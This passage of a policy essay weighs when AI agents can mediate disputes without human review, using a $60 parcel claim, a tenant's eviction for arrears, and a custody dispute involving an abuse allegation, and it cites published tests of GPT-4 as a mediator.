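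If an agent is to hand confused parties over to a person, it needs a definition of confusion that software can apply. Reasonable signs are that a party asks twice what a term means, contradicts herself about what she is agreeing to, or accepts an offer lower than one she has just refused. In a small refund dispute, a reply from a person the next day may be soon enough. A threat needs a response within minutes, and an operator without the staff to provide one shouldn't take disputes where threats are likely.

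A cooling-off period can backfire if a court deadline expires during it. The parties should agree in writing to pause any deadline they can, and the agent should not handle disputes in which a deadline can't be paused.

### A $60 parcel claim

A buyer says that her $60 parcel never arrived. The seller says that the carrier marked it as delivered.

Westermann and colleagues tested LLMediator on a similar case, in which Jane had ordered seeds that never came and John had no record of her order. GPT-4 asked both to stay respectful, asked Jane for a transaction number or confirmation email, and asked John to look for the order in his system. It didn't need to apply any law to do this. In the parcel dispute, an agent could ask for the tracking number and the carrier's delivery photo, then invite each side to propose a refund, a replacement or a split.

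Leaving out review is defensible here because the buyer can lose at most $60, review would cost more than it saved, and no human mediator would take the case at a price either side would pay. The operator still has to meet the conditions, but can do so cheaply with a three-day cooling-off period, a link to the consumer agency, and a lawyer who reads a sample of the chats each month.

The conclusion would change if most of these buyers could have got the full $60 elsewhere. Many banks and marketplaces refund buyers who claim in time for parcels that never arrived. An agent that talks a buyer into accepting $30 while that deadline passes has harmed her, even if each of its messages is true. The operator could avoid this by having the agent tell buyers about the refund scheme in its first message.

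### A tenant facing eviction for arrears

A tenant owes $2,400 in rent, and her landlord has started eviction proceedings. Both might prefer a payment plan to a hearing, and an agent could help them work one out in an evening. When Westermann and colleagues tested GPT-4 on a dispute over a CAD 400 loan, it proposed a plan that accounted for the borrower's unemployment, with more time to pay or less interest.

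The same kind of suggestion is riskier when a home is at stake. A payment plan may have the tenant admit she owes the full amount, although she might have had a defense based on repairs the landlord never made. It may also let the landlord evict her without a new hearing if she misses one payment. If an agent describes such a document as "a plan to keep your home," the description isn't clearly false, but it leaves out the most important term.

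Court deadlines make this worse. A tenant in California has ten court days to respond to an eviction lawsuit, so a week of negotiation and a week of cooling off could use up the whole period. If she thinks talking to the agent counts as a response, she may lose by default.

An unreviewed agent should therefore not propose or draft terms in this dispute. Even if losing her home costs the tenant only $5,000 in moving expenses, a lost deposit and missed work, review is worth far more than it costs, and that figure leaves out a child's change of school. An agent could still collect the rent records and the dates of the notice and hearing, and pass them to a housing adviser. If there is no adviser, a tool that explains the court process from checked local texts would be safer than one that negotiates.

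A court could defend leaving an agent's individual messages unreviewed if it paused the deadline during mediation, had someone go through every agreement with the tenant before it took effect, and found in a pilot study that tenants who used the agent kept their homes at least as often as those who got human help. A person would then check the result before the tenant could lose her home because of it.

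### Separated parents and an allegation of abuse

Two separated parents disagree about where their children will live, and the mother alleges that the father abused her. She has no lawyer and wants the matter to end.

An agent has some attractions even here. The parents would not have to sit in the same room, and the Mail & Guardian piece argues that AI can keep their history out of the exchange by rewording what each writes in neutral terms. But a victim of abuse may need the original wording as a warning. If the father writes "you know what happens when you make me angry" and the agent turns it into a request for calm discussion, it has hidden a threat from the mother and perhaps from a court.

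Popescu argues in AFCC Ontario that survivors often disclose danger only after someone has built trust with them over time, and that it matters who asks and how. A text agent can't hear hesitation in an answer. It also can't tell whether the father is standing behind the mother while she types, or typing for her.

Ward concedes in National Magazine that even experienced professionals miss coercive control and that no checklist catches it reliably. Under his rule, mediation stops whenever a party signals a safety concern by any route, and that party then decides whether to continue. In this case the mother has already made an allegation, so his system would stop the mediation. Letting her decide is right in principle, but if she is afraid of the father, she may choose to continue because refusing would anger him.

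The rule also does nothing for people who never signal a problem. Suppose 1,000 couples enter a mandatory system, 200 of them involve abuse, and screening catches 80% of those cases. The other 40 victims then negotiate with their abusers through the agent. A human screener would miss some too, but more victims could stay away if the system were voluntary.

No agent should mediate between these parents, even if a person approves each message. A reviewer who reads "Would Friday at 5 p.m. at your home work for the handover?" may see nothing wrong with it, because the danger comes from the parents' relationship. A cooling-off period doesn't help much either, because the mother may be just as afraid a week later. Someone trained to handle domestic abuse cases should speak to her alone and decide with her whether any form of mediation is safe, while a judge deals with urgent questions about the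 children.

The strongest reason to reconsider would be evidence that automated screening and monitoring detect coercion at least as well as trained people do. That evidence would have to come from real families, followed for long enough to learn who had been abused. Even then, the mother would first need private advice from a specialist, and the choice to use the agent would have to be hers.
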